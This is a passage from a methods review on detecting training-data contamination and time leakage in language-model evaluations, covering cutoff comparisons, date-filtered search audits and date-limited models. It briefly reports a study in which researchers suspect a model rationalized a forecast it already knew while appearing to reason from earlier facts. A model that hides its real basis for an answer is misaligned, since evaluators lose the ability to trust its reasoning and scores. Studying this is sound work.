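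Rewriting had less effect on multiple-choice questions about news events from Wikipedia. Rewriting a question can't give a model knowledge of an event that happened after its training. GPT-3.5 Turbo's drop shrank from 2.7 points to 0.6, and GPT-4's drop of 1.0 became a rise of 2.8. But GPT-4o mini still fell by 5.0 points, compared with 7.6 on the original questions.

### Tracing answers to training documents

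To find out why the wording matters, Zhang, Dev and colleagues used OLMo2-7B-Instruct, whose training data is open. They chose 40 arXiv papers from that data and wrote one fill-in-the-blank question and one theorem-style question for each. They then estimated which training documents had most influenced the model's answers. An influence function estimates how much an answer's probability would change if one document had counted slightly more in training:

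influence(z) ≈ −∇f(θ)ᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

θ stands for the model's internal numbers, f is the log-probability of the answer, and L is the loss on document z. The symbol ∇ marks the direction in which a small change to θ would raise a quantity fastest. G approximates how sharply the loss curves, and λI is a small correction that keeps the calculation stable. A document scores highly if training on it would change θ in a way that makes the answer more likely.

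The researchers ranked 10,000 sampled documents, including the 40 papers. The source paper came first for 77.5% of the fill-in-the-blank questions and was in the top three for all of them. For the theorem-style questions, it came first for 17.5% and was in the top three for 25%.

This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it. A fill-in-the-blank question repeats most of the abstract, so the method might link it to the paper whether or not the model remembered the missing words. The 17.5% figure, or 7 papers out of 40, is also far above the 1 in 10,000 expected by chance, so the theorem-style questions still had some connection to their sources.

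The researchers note that 40 papers is a small sample, and they say they are not claiming that a model without a drop is uncontaminated. They call the rise after the cutoff an open puzzle. One possible explanation they give is that the growing number of arXiv papers includes more trivial results, which would make the later questions easier.

### A drop on later neuroscience papers

Cui (2026), in *InquiTree*, found lower scores on later papers using a very different kind of test. Cui turned 30 neuroscience papers into guided investigations. An AI agent receives a research topic, proposes what to examine next and designs a study. The software matches the proposal to a study in the paper, giving hints if necessary, and reports the result. At the end, the agent states its conclusions. For each of the paper's conclusions, a language model awards 1, 0.6 or 0, and the software multiplies that score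 by the share of the supporting results that the agent found.

Four of the five models tested, all but DeepSeek-R1, did worse on papers published after their cutoffs. Cui takes this as strong evidence that the models rely on familiar knowledge and struggle with new science, but also says that contamination or missing facts could explain the drop.

Thirty papers are too few to settle the matter. If a model's score varies between papers with a standard deviation of 0.15, and 20 papers come from before its cutoff and 10 from after, the gap would have a margin of error of about 0.11. That is large compared with the models' average scores, which were only 0.16 to 0.30. The four models' agreement adds less evidence than it seems to, because they all worked on the same papers.

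The cutoffs are also doubtful. Cui lists July 2024 for DeepSeek-R1, but *Test of Time* gives that date for the later version, R1-0528. If Cui tested the original, some papers counted as part of its training data may have been published too late to be included. This could have hidden a drop in DeepSeek-R1, the only model that didn't show one. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Cui lists 1 September 2025, the month it was released, which would have left very little time for training.

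The results of *InquiTree* and *Test of Time* may be compatible. A theorem question can often be solved with decades-old mathematics. Choosing the next experiment in neuroscience depends much more on recent findings, so a model with older knowledge is at a disadvantage even if it never memorized any papers.

### Why the gap alone is not enough

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, tried the standard check on questions whose answers the models could not have memorized. They scored five leading models on questions about real events from ForecastBench, a forecasting benchmark, using only events decided at least 30 days after each model's cutoff. They then split each model's questions at the middle date. Four of the five did significantly better on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061 on the Brier scale relative to a crowd's forecasts. An evaluator who mistook the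 middle date for the cutoff would have wrongly concluded that all four had memorized the answers.

The likely cause is that a model knows more about the background to events soon after its cutoff than to those a year later. When Zhang and Stadie tested all five models on the same short period, from March to July 2026, the gaps shrank to between 0.001 and 0.017, and none was significant.

They also proved that before-and-after scores alone can't measure contamination. The measured loss can be written as

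m = m₀ − L

where m₀ is the loss the model would have without any leaked answers, and L is the reduction due to the leak. After the cutoff L is zero, so the evaluator sees m₀ directly. Before the cutoff the evaluator sees only m. If the average Brier score there is 0.15, m₀ could be anything from 0.15 to 1, the worst possible score, so L could be anything from 0 to 0.85. More questions would measure the 0.15 more precisely without narrowing that range. Equal scores on both sides prove nothing either, because a leak could be making up for harder questions in the earlier period.

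Background knowledge can push the gap in either direction. Zhang, Petrui and colleagues suggest that a model has better background knowledge of the topics of papers published just after its cutoff than of those from years before. If so, the later questions would be easier. But they would be harder if they depend on findings missing from the model's training data.

A wrong cutoff usually makes a real drop look smaller. If having read the answers raises accuracy by 10 points, but a third of the questions counted as post-cutoff were in the training data, the measured drop would be only 6.7 points. Effective cutoffs can differ from reported ones by more than a year, so errors of this size are plausible.

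A small difference may also mean that the test was too small. Li and colleagues compared GPT-4.1's forecasts of research directions for periods before and after its reported cutoff. At least one of the model's top five predictions succeeded in 74.4% of the earlier cases and 72.8% of the later ones. The difference of 1.6 percentage points had a 95% interval from −5.3 to 8.5, so there could still be a moderate leak. The researchers did not conclude from this result that their benchmark was free of contamination. CUSP, a benchmark for scientific predictions, also shows only small differences before and after the cutoff.

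### Comparing two models

The remedy is to bring in a second model with a different cutoff. Both models answer the same questions from the same two periods, and the evaluator subtracts one model's drop from the other's:

D = (A_before − A_after) − (B_before − B_after)

A is the accuracy of the model under test, whose cutoff falls between the two periods. B is the accuracy of a comparison model whose cutoff comes before both periods. The numbers in this table are invented.

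| Model | Cutoff | Accuracy, January–June 2024 | Accuracy, January–June 2025 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, under test | September 2024 | 52% | 40% | 12 points |
| B, for comparison | December 2023 | 41% | 36% | 5 points |

Model B could not have read the answers from either period, so its 5-point drop must have another cause, such as harder questions. Subtracting B's drop from A's gives an estimated leak effect of D = 12 − 5 = 7 points. Without the leak, A would have scored about 45% on the earlier questions instead of 52%.

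The calculation assumes that A's accuracy would have changed by the same number of points as B's if A had not read any of the answers. A constant difference in ability between the models cancels out, but harder questions and ageing knowledge must affect both models' accuracy equally.

A very weak comparison model breaks this assumption. If B scored 6% and 5%, its scores would barely reflect the increase in difficulty, and D would be 11 points. Zhang and Stadie demonstrated this by comparing a Qwen model with the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, which raised the estimated leak to 0.055 on the Brier scale. They found no significant leak with GPT-5, which they had chosen because it matched the Qwen model more closely.

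Ageing knowledge can cause the opposite error. In the invented example, B's knowledge is nine months older than A's, which may lower its score more on the 2025 questions. If that accounts for 2 of B's 5 points, the real leak is 9 points rather than 7.

An evaluator can't test the assumption directly, but can look for signs that it fails. One check is to repeat the calculation around a date that is neither model's cutoff. D should then be close to zero. Another is to compare the two models month by month on questions that are new to both. If one steadily gains on the other, the comparison is unreliable.

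Zhang and Stadie applied a version of this method to LiveCodeBench. Their comparison models had cutoffs in 2025, so the training data for those models may have included problems from both sides of the dates being tested. That is acceptable as long as the models benefited equally on both sides. GPT-4o had an excess drop of 9.0 points at its cutoff, which Zhang and Stadie put at October 2023, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had one of 9.5 points at its cutoff, April 2024. Neither model had a significant drop at any of the other five dates tested. A general increase in difficulty would not produce two drops six months apart, each only in the model with that cutoff, so this is much better evidence of contamination than the original gap.

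*What Improves During Pretraining?* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used benchmark release dates in a similar way. It tested eight small models, each trained on web pages from a single year between 2017 and 2024, on several benchmarks released between 2018 and 2021. If copies of a benchmark had spread online, models from later years should have predicted its answers better, beyond any trend shared by all the benchmarks. The researchers found no such change. But this result covers only the web text used for those eight models, and a leak could still have reached other models through other data.

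Zhang, Dev and colleagues tested two models with different cutoffs from each developer, which is nearly the right design. But their before-and-after averages can't be compared between models, because each model's averages are split at its own cutoff and so cover different periods. Their month-by-month scores would allow a comparison over the same periods.

### How many questions it takes

Most before-and-after tests are too small to detect the gaps they are looking for. The number of questions needed on each side is approximately

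n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / δ²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the accuracies in the two periods, and δ is the smallest gap worth detecting. For a test at the 5% level, which would wrongly report a gap one time in twenty if none existed, z₁ is 1.96. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a gap of size δ, z₂ is 0.84. If accuracy is near 40% and the gap is 3 points, then

n = 2.8² × (0.24 + 0.24) / 0.03² ≈ 4,200

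The test therefore needs about 8,400 independent questions in total. Detecting a gap of 5 points would take about 1,500 questions on each side, and detecting a gap of 10 points would take about 380 on each side.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example in which 969 questions are enough to detect a 3-point difference between two models answering the same questions. Questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, so much of the variation cancels out. A before-and-after test doesn't have this advantage because it compares scores on different questions.

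In the two-model calculation, estimating D to the same precision again takes about 4,200 questions in each period if the models' results on individual questions have a correlation of 0.5, and 8,400 if they are uncorrelated. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, includes sample-size calculations for correlated models.

*Test of Time* was too small to reliably detect a change in any one model. With its 787 physics questions split evenly and accuracy near 40%, a gap would have needed to be about 10 percentage points to have an 80% chance of being detected. The largest change in physics was 5.9 points.

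Questions from the same paper also provide less information than questions from separate papers. A model that remembers an abstract may fill all five of its blanks, so in the worst case 2,000 blanks from 400 abstracts provide only as much information as 400 independent questions. On one reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error. Asking each question several times and averaging the results helps somewhat, because it reduces the randomness in the model's answers. In Miller's example, six answers per question cut the variance by five-ninths, and no number of repeats could cut it by more than two-thirds.

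Even a large archive can't easily supply 4,200 questions per side. Zhang, Dev and colleagues got about one question from every 12 papers. At that rate, astronomy's 1,555 papers a month would yield about 126 questions, and an evaluator would need 33 months of papers on each side of the cutoff to detect a 3-point gap. Over more than five years, changes in the questions' topics and difficulty could easily shift scores by more than 3 points. Detecting a 10-point gap is more realistic because it takes only about three months of papers on each side.

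## Keeping later information out of search and prompts

In retrospective forecasting, an evaluator picks a past date, asks a model about something that became known later, and lets it read only what was public by that date. The evaluator can score the answer immediately instead of waiting months for new findings, because the outcome is already on record. But the evaluation still relies on a present-day search engine, web pages and question writer, which may reveal information from after that date.

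### One question and six leaks

Suppose an evaluator in 2026 sets the date at 31 December 2024 and asks a model for the probability that DESI's next analysis, combined with cosmic microwave background data, will favour changing dark energy at 3 sigma or more. The analysis did favour it, at 3.1 sigma.

| Stage | How the 2025 result could reach the model |
|---|---|
| Choice of question | The evaluator picks this question because the evidence grew |
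| Wording | The evaluator sets the threshold at 3 sigma, knowing that the figure was 3.1 |
| Search results | A 2026 search engine puts papers on changing dark energy first |
| Updated pages | An encyclopedia article from 2019 now describes the 2025 result |
| Citation counts | The 2024 paper's count includes citations from 2025, and the list of citing papers names the new one |
| Paper revisions | The authors of a 2024 preprint revised it in mid-2025 to discuss the new data |

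The first two leaks are in the question itself. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, point out that news reports favour things that happened. On one set of yes-or-no questions generated from news articles, even weak classifiers were right more than 80% of the time. Sometimes logic alone gives the answer. If a question about whether anyone will detect a dark-matter particle before 2040 is graded in 2026, the answer must be yes, because a "no" can't be confirmed until 2040. Paleka and colleagues found shortcuts of this kind in at least 3.8% of one published question set and 10% of another.

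*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) takes many of its questions from calendars of scheduled announcements to keep hindsight out of the wording. A fixed rule sets each question's threshold from figures published before the forecast date. For DESI, the rule could be "higher than in the first-year analysis".

A search tool with a date limit can still reveal later papers through its citation data. *Competing at Every Price Point with Agentic Evolution* (2026) describes a scholarly search service that leaves papers published after the cutoff out of its search results but not out of its lists of citing papers. An agent using it could open the 2024 DESI paper and find the 2025 one among the papers that cite it.

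### Scoring a forecast

Researchers usually measure the effect of a leak with the Brier score:

BS = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the forecast for question i, yᵢ is its outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), and N is the number of questions. A model that gives the DESI question 60% scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. If it then finds a leaked headline and raises its forecast to 95%, it scores 0.0025. If the outcome had been no, the 95% forecast would have scored 0.9025. A model that always answers 50% scores 0.25.

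A forecaster who believes the chance of an event is q but reports p expects a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². This is lowest, and therefore best, when p = q, so exaggerating worsens the expected score. Scores on different question sets aren't comparable because, as Paleka and colleagues note, someone who always gives the true base rate b scores b(1 − b) on average. That is 0.25 for even chances and 0.0475 for events that happen one time in twenty.

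### An audit of date-filtered search

The usual safeguard is a search engine's date filter. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's filter on 393 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, using each question's opening date as the cutoff. A language model wrote 10 to 20 searches per question, which together returned about 100 pages. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b then read every page alongside the correct answer and scored the leak from 0 (nothing useful from after the cutoff) to 4 (the page reveals the answer).

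For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained a major leak (a score of 3 or 4), and for 41%, at least one page revealed the answer. DuckDuckGo did worse, at 81% and 55%.

One question from November 2021 was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. Google returned a missile database from 2017 that had been updated through 2023, and a 2016 article with a "related articles" box about a launch in December 2023. Another page mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023 but gave 2020 as its last update, so a second check of the date on the page would have missed it. When the question was whether the US and Iran would go to war by 2024, a timeline of their conflict that ran to 2025 revealed the answer by not including a war.

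The percentages depend heavily on the judge's accuracy, because a question counts if even one of its roughly 100 pages is bad. If the judge wrongly gave a 4 to one page in 200, about 39% of questions would have at least one such page. The researchers found good agreement between the judge and people on 134 pages, but that sample is too small to rule out such a low error rate.

A forecasting experiment gives better evidence that the leaks were real. gpt-oss-120b forecast 93 questions from 2025, after its training cutoff. Its error was 0.244 with no pages, 0.242 with only clean pages, and 0.108 with only pages the judge had scored 3 or 4, so leaked pages can more than halve the measured error. The average effect on a real test is probably smaller, because each of the 93 questions had a page with a score of 4, and the model received the leaky pages without any clean ones mixed in. The judge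 also knew the answers, so it may have given higher scores to pages that happened to point the right way.

### Old pages in a new order

The order of search results can reveal later information even if every updated page is removed. When someone limits a search to 2018, the engine ranks the old pages using today's methods. Paleka and colleagues searched Google for "wuhan", limited to pages from before December 2018, and the city's Institute of Virology featured prominently in the results. Few people outside the field had heard of the institute before the Covid-19 pandemic.

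An agent may read only the first ten results, so their order works as a hint. For example, ten of 200 papers from 2024 on dark energy might argue that it changes over time. If a 2026 search engine puts eight of those ten on its first page, the agent will greatly overestimate how seriously astronomers took the idea in 2024, even though the text of the papers is unchanged.

Paleka and colleagues can't prove that hindsight caused the Wuhan result, because nobody outside Google can rerun its 2018 ranking. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Historical Corpus Is Not a Historical System*, tested for such an effect in a search system they controlled. They kept the documents, index and queries the same and changed only whether the system's record of other searches included later ones. Including later searches raised the share of relevant items that reached the top 100 results by 2.6 to 5.2 percentage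 points. Their main tests used artificial sequences of queries, so the effect in a commercial search engine could be larger or smaller. Still, an evaluator has to freeze the system's record of other searches as well as its documents.

### Telling a model to forget

Some evaluators try to stop a model from using its own memory of later events by adding an instruction such as "use only knowledge available before 1 January 2023". *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on nine models with 470 Metaculus questions (477 in the paper's summary). About 200 of the questions had resolved before every model's cutoff, and the rest had resolved after all of the cutoffs. If the instruction worked, the models would do equally well on both groups.

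The instruction closed only 48% of the gap between the groups. People on Metaculus scored 0.232 on the earlier group and 0.243 on the later one, so the later questions were hardly more difficult. DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.1 did about equally well on questions that neither could have memorized, but on questions from the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204. The researchers attribute this difference to DeepSeek's later cutoff. Some of the difference may come from fresher background knowledge, which Zhang and Stadie found can produce gaps almost as large without any leak.

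Asking the models to reason step by step made little further difference. Over 98% of the written reasoning referred to nothing after the stated date, but the gap remained. The gap was larger for the three models trained specifically for reasoning (0.097) than for the other six (0.067). With so few models, this difference could reflect how much they remember more than how they reason.

Gemini 2.5 Flash openly broke the rule when it gave a 100% chance that a country would join NATO in 2023, recalling that Turkey and Hungary had already ratified the accession. Other cases are harder to judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 4% chance of a lasting ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine by 2024, arguing that ceasefires were rare in past wars. The researchers suspect that it was rationalizing an outcome it knew, but a careful forecaster could have given the same answer. The study shows that an old question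 doesn't become a fair test just because the model is told to ignore later information or because its reasoning shows no sign of using it.

In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) propose a partial remedy. In Self-Recall, the model first restates its assumed cutoff in one sentence. In Question-Recall, it first summarizes relevant facts from before the cutoff in one sentence, with their years. They tested both on three models, using questions from *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025). The hardest were multiple-choice questions about outcomes that later events had changed. GPT-4o's success rate on these was 50.5% with the plain instruction, 66.4% with Self-Recall followed by Question-Recall, and 25.1% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

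They also asked Llama 3.3 70B whether 900 historical events had ever occurred, with assumed cutoffs from zero to nine years before the year of each event, so the correct answer was always no. The two prompts together raised the success rate from 72.0% to 89.5%. But a model can pass this test by recalling the event's date and comparing it with the cutoff, which uses the knowledge it is supposed to ignore. The results show that recall prompts help a model act as if it were in the past. The researchers didn't test forecasts, so the results don't show that those would be free of later knowledge.

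### Working from a frozen archive

An open archive lets an evaluator control the model's reading much more reliably than its memory. For the DESI question, the procedure would be as follows:

1. **Fix the snapshot.** Copy every astronomy paper that arXiv had released by 31 December 2024, record a checksum of the collection, and block access to everything else. *FutureSim* (2026), which gives agents a fixed collection of dated news articles, also disables commands that fetch web pages, since an agent could use them to bypass the search tool.
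2. **Keep first versions only.** A revision from before the date would be legitimate, but a rule without exceptions is easier to check. For Wikipedia, Wang and colleagues use the last revision before the date.
3. **Rebuild the metadata as of the date.** Count only citations from papers in the snapshot, and remove journal references and comments added later, much as the forecasting benchmark PreScience aligns its metadata by date. Rank results using the snapshot alone. One suitable method is BM25, which favours documents that contain the query's rarer words. Clear any stored searches.
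4. **Log the retrieval.** Save every query, the ranked results, and the version of each document that the agent opened, so that others can repeat the search.
5. **Audit the outputs for leaks.** Check every claim in the model's explanation against the date, including claims that don't come from a retrieved document.

For the last step, Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, split an explanation into single claims and calculate

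leaked share = Σ |φᵢ| ℓᵢ / Σ |φᵢ|

ℓᵢ is 1 if claim i became public only after the date and 0 otherwise. φᵢ is the claim's average effect on the forecast when added to different combinations of the other claims. If three claims have effects of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and only the last is too late, the leaked share is 25%. On 827 questions too recent for the three tested models to have memorized, the share was 17–18% with date-filtered search and below 1% without search. This supports the Google audit with a different method.

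A frozen archive can provide most of the benefit of search. Wang and colleagues gave eight models 287 questions dated 1 July 2026. With an archive of about 20 million earlier news pages, plus old Wikipedia revisions, the models improved about four-fifths as much as they did with the archive and screened live web pages together. The archive fell short mainly in technology, health and culture, where the decisive facts were often on company and regulator websites. The shortfall should be smaller in astronomy, since its archive holds most of the field's papers.

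Live pages also carry more risk. Wang and colleagues had a language model screen each page without showing it the question or the answer, and it withheld 16% of 302,561 pages. In a more careful second review of 3,087 pages, they found 14 that the first review had wrongly let through. Even at that 0.5% rate, an agent offered 100 pages would have a better than one-in-three chance of receiving at least one leak.

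None of this changes what the model learned in training. A model trained on text from 2026 could search the frozen archive, open only the 2024 DESI paper, cite it correctly, and still answer 95% because it remembers the 2025 result. A reviewer who checked the log and the explanation would find nothing wrong.

Even a vague memory of the outcome can improve a model's score. Zhang and Stadie model a leak as moving the forecast a fraction w of the way from its leak-free value to the true outcome. The remaining error is 1 − w times the original, so the Brier score, where lower is better, falls by a fraction 1 − (1 − w)². If a model's leak-free forecast for DESI is 60% and a vague memory moves it halfway to the truth, it answers 80% and its score falls from 0.16 to 0.04, which is three-quarters of the improvement that perfect recall would give. To avoid this, an evaluator has to ask about results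 published after the model's training ended, or use a date-limited model.

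## Training models on text that ends at a chosen date

The most direct way to stop a model from remembering a result is to leave that result out of its training text. A model trained from scratch on text ending on 31 December 2024 would have no memory of the 2025 DESI paper, whereas researchers can only prompt an existing model to ignore what it has already learned. A date-limited model would also provide the baseline that commercial models lack. But keeping later text out of a huge collection is hard, and the date-limited models released so far are small.

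### Dating the documents

The safe rule is to date each document by the latest time any of it could have been written. *SciTBERT* (Gebhart and Funk, 2026) applied this rule to scientific papers, US patent applications and educational web pages, and trained a separate model for each year from 2013 to 2025. It dated papers by publication year, patents by application year, and web pages by the year Common Crawl copied them. A page written in 2009 and copied in 2015 therefore counts as 2015. The rule keeps some legitimate text out of the earlier models, but dating documents too early would let later text in.

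The dates on the papers and patents may not show when the text was written or became public. Gebhart and Funk took the papers from a 2026 copy of the Semantic Scholar database, so a preprint dated 2015 could contain text from 2018 if the database stored a revised version under the original year. US patent applications usually stay confidential for 18 months after filing, so the 2015 model may have learned from applications that the public couldn't read until 2017.

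The opposite error affected TypewriterLM, a model with a cutoff of 1913. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes its training collection of 54 billion tokens, almost 98% of which came from books in Harvard's library. The library's main date for a journal or other series can be the year the series began. A volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States* that describes the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 got into the collection because the series started in 1882. The finished model could give the year Czechoslovakia was founded. An earlier version also described the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably because of a congressional journal that began in 1789.

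Some collections have no publication dates. Liu (2026), in *Lüshi-1840*, wanted to train a model on Chinese text written before 1840 and first dated each book by the first dynasty name in its opening lines. This method misdated work by Liang Qichao, a writer who died in 1929, because his surname is also the name of a dynasty that ended in 557. The resulting collection contained very little from the Qing dynasty, which began in 1644, but the name of a reign that began in 1875 occurred 2,633 times.

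Liu started again and had Claude Sonnet 5.5 classify 9,643 books by title, category, length and opening characters. The model only assigned labels, so none of its writing entered the training data. After removing late, undatable and duplicate books, Liu had 12,262 books totaling 1.28 billion characters.

### Removing later additions

A correctly dated book may still contain later text, such as a library stamp, a modern introduction or an editor's footnotes. Luo and colleagues used rules to delete ownership stamps, web addresses and publishers' details. Liu deleted paragraphs that mentioned later reigns, Western calendar years or modern scholars. Most of these markers then disappeared from the collection, which confirms that the deletion rules ran but not that they removed all later text.

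Liu therefore searched the filtered text for signs of later writing that the filtering rules had not used. One medical classic still had 2,741 notes by its editor from 1924, and at least four whole books seemed to date from after 1840. Other developers would benefit from holding back some search terms in the same way, since searching again with the filter's own terms won't find the text it missed.

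Talkie, with 13 billion parameters, was the largest model of this kind that its developers knew of in April 2026. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (*Introducing talkie*, 2026) trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They filtered out documents whose short word sequences looked too modern.

Nearly all of this text came from paper, and scanning software made many errors transcribing it. In controlled experiments, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer AI transcription is more accurate, but Levine and colleagues found that it sometimes inserted modern facts into old pages. They are now building their own transcription system.

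### Building the tokenizer and training

A tokenizer splits text into the pieces that a model processes and gives common words their own piece. A tokenizer built from modern text might have a single piece for "photon", which would mark the word as important even in a model meant to know nothing after 1900. This leak is probably small but easy to prevent. Gebhart and Funk built a separate tokenizer for each year, and Luo and colleagues built one from their historical text.

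The developer then trains the model from random starting values, because continuing from an existing model would carry over whatever that model had learned. Old text is scarce, so Luo and colleagues trained TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters, by going through their text about 2.6 times.

The SciTBERT models are much smaller, at 149 million parameters, and they produce embeddings of documents instead of written answers. Researchers can use these embeddings to find related papers and patents. Gebhart and Funk also trained a second version of each model on citation links between documents that existed by the end of the model's cutoff year. On finding related documents, the 2013 citation version scored 49.8 on average, slightly above the 49.4 of the best comparison model, which had no date limit. The cutoff therefore did little to reduce performance on this task. However, these tests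 measure how useful the embeddings are. The evidence that no later text got in comes from how the researchers built the training data.

The 2020 model shows why differences between years need cautious interpretation. Without citation training, it scored 27.5 on the same task, compared with 39.1 for the 2019 model and 30.0 for the 2021 model. Retraining it from new random values didn't help, and Gebhart and Funk suspect an interaction between the tokenizer and that year's data. An evaluator who compared only 2019 and 2020 might have concluded that a year of new science made the model worse.

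### What models of old text can do

Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" of talkie with the same design and amount of computation, but on web text. The twin did better on standard tests, especially those of factual knowledge. Removing questions that made no sense from a 1930 point of view roughly halved the gap. The two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and arithmetic.

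The twin helps show how much training on old text hurts performance, but the difference between the two models' scores doesn't measure the effect of any single later finding, because the collections also differ in subject matter, style and transcription quality.

Python didn't exist in 1930, so writing it is a good test of whether a model trained on older text can use new information. Levine and colleagues gave models trained on pre-1931 text a few example programs, then problems from HumanEval, with 100 attempts at each. The models solved some, though far fewer than models trained on the web. All the correct programs were either one line long or small changes to an example. In the best case they describe, talkie was given a program that shifts each letter five places forward and wrote one that shifts it back, by changing a plus sign to a minus. This is a modest inference, but the model can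 hardly have memorized the answer unless modern text leaked into its training data.

On an easy set of grade-school science questions, TypewriterLM scored 43.3% and talkie 55.8% in tests by Luo and colleagues. Qwen3-4B, a modern model with fewer parameters than either, scored 77.4%. The questions are in modern English, which puts models trained on older text at a disadvantage. When the researchers rewrote a test about everyday situations in older prose, TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while Qwen3-4B's fell from 66.2% to 54.0%.

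### Measuring surprise by year

One test for leaks measures how surprising a model finds descriptions of events from different years. A model that had read nothing after 1930 should find later events more surprising. The usual measure is bits per byte:

BPB = NLL / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

NLL is the model's total loss on the description, and dividing by ln 2 converts it to bits. Dividing by length makes long and short descriptions comparable. If an 80-byte description has a total loss of 66.5, its surprise is 66.5 / (0.693 × 80) ≈ 1.2 bits per byte.

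Levine and colleagues calculated this for nearly 5,000 events from a *New York Times* history feature and averaged the results by decade. For talkie, surprise rose after 1930, most clearly for the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues found a similar rise for TypewriterLM on 2,344 events from Wikipedia timelines, while the curve for a modern Llama model stayed fairly flat.

These curves show that most later text is missing from the training data, but they are poor at detecting small leaks. On the Wikipedia events, talkie averaged 1.138 bits per byte before its cutoff and 1.605 after it. If its training data had covered about one in every hundred later events, and it had predicted those as well as earlier ones, the later average would have fallen by less than 0.005, to about 1.600, which is too small a change to notice.

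Liu tested the method more thoroughly, using a history of the Qing dynasty that scholars compiled between 1914 and 1927. Liu divided each model's surprise by that of a modern model to allow for passages that are hard for any model. For Lüshi-1840, this relative surprise was 0.958 for events up to 1820 and 1.326 for events after 1840, an increase by a factor of 1.38. The factor was about 1.00 for modern general-purpose models.

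The rise was gradual and began well before the intended cutoff. Relative surprise rose from a low of 0.88 for the 1770s to 1.04 for the 1820s and 1.20 for the 1840s. Liu points out that the court chronicles in the training data stop in 1820, because officials did not compile the next reign's chronicles until 1856. To measure the effect of such missing sources, Liu trained two smaller models that were identical except that one also received later court records and books, which added 2.7% to its text. The extra text reduced the factor from 1.33 to 1.16. The two models' results were almost the same for every decade up to the 1810s and diverged from the 1820s onwards.

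Liu concludes that the curve measures how much a model's training text overlaps with the sources of the test text, and that the curve's shape can't establish a cutoff year. A model trained first on modern Chinese text and then on an eighteenth-century collection had a similarly shaped curve, level up to the 1810s and rising from the 1820s, with a factor of 1.20. In science, a model could therefore seem to have a 2015 cutoff merely because its developer collected few papers from later years.

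The curves also failed to reveal the known contamination in Liu's first model, but a more specific test did. Given a list of reign names up to the one current in 1840, that model ranked the first character of the next name as the most likely continuation, while the rebuilt model ranked it 203rd. An astronomer could test TypewriterLM similarly by listing the planets as far as Neptune and checking how it ranks Pluto, which nobody had discovered by 1913. But Liu warns that none of these tests would detect the late material still in the rebuilt collection.

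### Asking about later events

In a recall test, researchers ask the model directly about events before and after its cutoff. When someone asked talkie who was president of the United States in 1936 and which laws he had signed, it named Franklin Roosevelt and three New Deal laws. A model trained only on text up to 1930 might have guessed Roosevelt, who was then governor of New York and a likely candidate, but not the names of the laws. The answer contained mistakes, such as dating two of the laws to 1935 instead of 1933, but it is still evidence that later text leaked into the training data.

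Levine and colleagues attribute this answer to the 13-billion-parameter model in one place and to an earlier, smaller version in another. They add that the larger model knows some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Their claim that such models are "contamination-free by construction" is therefore too strong.

Luo and colleagues developed a scored version of the recall test, in which they gave each model a description of an event and asked for the year and an explanation. Their strict rule required the right year and correct information that wasn't in the description, while their relaxed rule required only the additional information.

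| Model | Cutoff | Earlier events recalled, strict | Earlier events recalled, relaxed | Later events recalled, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-1900, instruction-tuned | 1900 | 5.6% | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| TypewriterLM, instruction-tuned | 1913 | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| talkie, before post-training | 1930 | 2.9% | 8.8% | 0.3% |
| talkie, after post-training | 1930 | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.9% |

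TimeCapsuleLLM's perfect score for not recalling later events is almost no evidence against leakage, since it could hardly recall earlier ones either. Talkie had the same problem before post-training, which raised its recall of earlier events from 8.8% to 53.3%, probably in large part by teaching it to answer questions. A leak test run before post-training would have missed much of what the model had learned.

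Talkie's 0.9% is about nine correct answers on 1,025 later events. If the model recalled leaked events as readily as earlier ones, which it got right 53.3% of the time, about 1.7% of the later events would be in its training data (0.9 / 53.3). The true share could well be higher, because a leaked event probably appears in fewer documents and is harder to recall. It could also be lower if some of the nine answers were good guesses. The result is weak evidence about leaks of obscure scientific findings, because the events are mostly famous ones that a modern Gemini model already knew, and the same model graded the answers.

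For a particular finding, searching the training text is more reliable than either test. Luo and colleagues released their collection, so anyone can search it. Talkie's developers have released the model but not its training text. Simon Willison quotes Levine as promising to share the data later or, if that proves impossible, at least the scripts to reproduce it.

### The Einstein test

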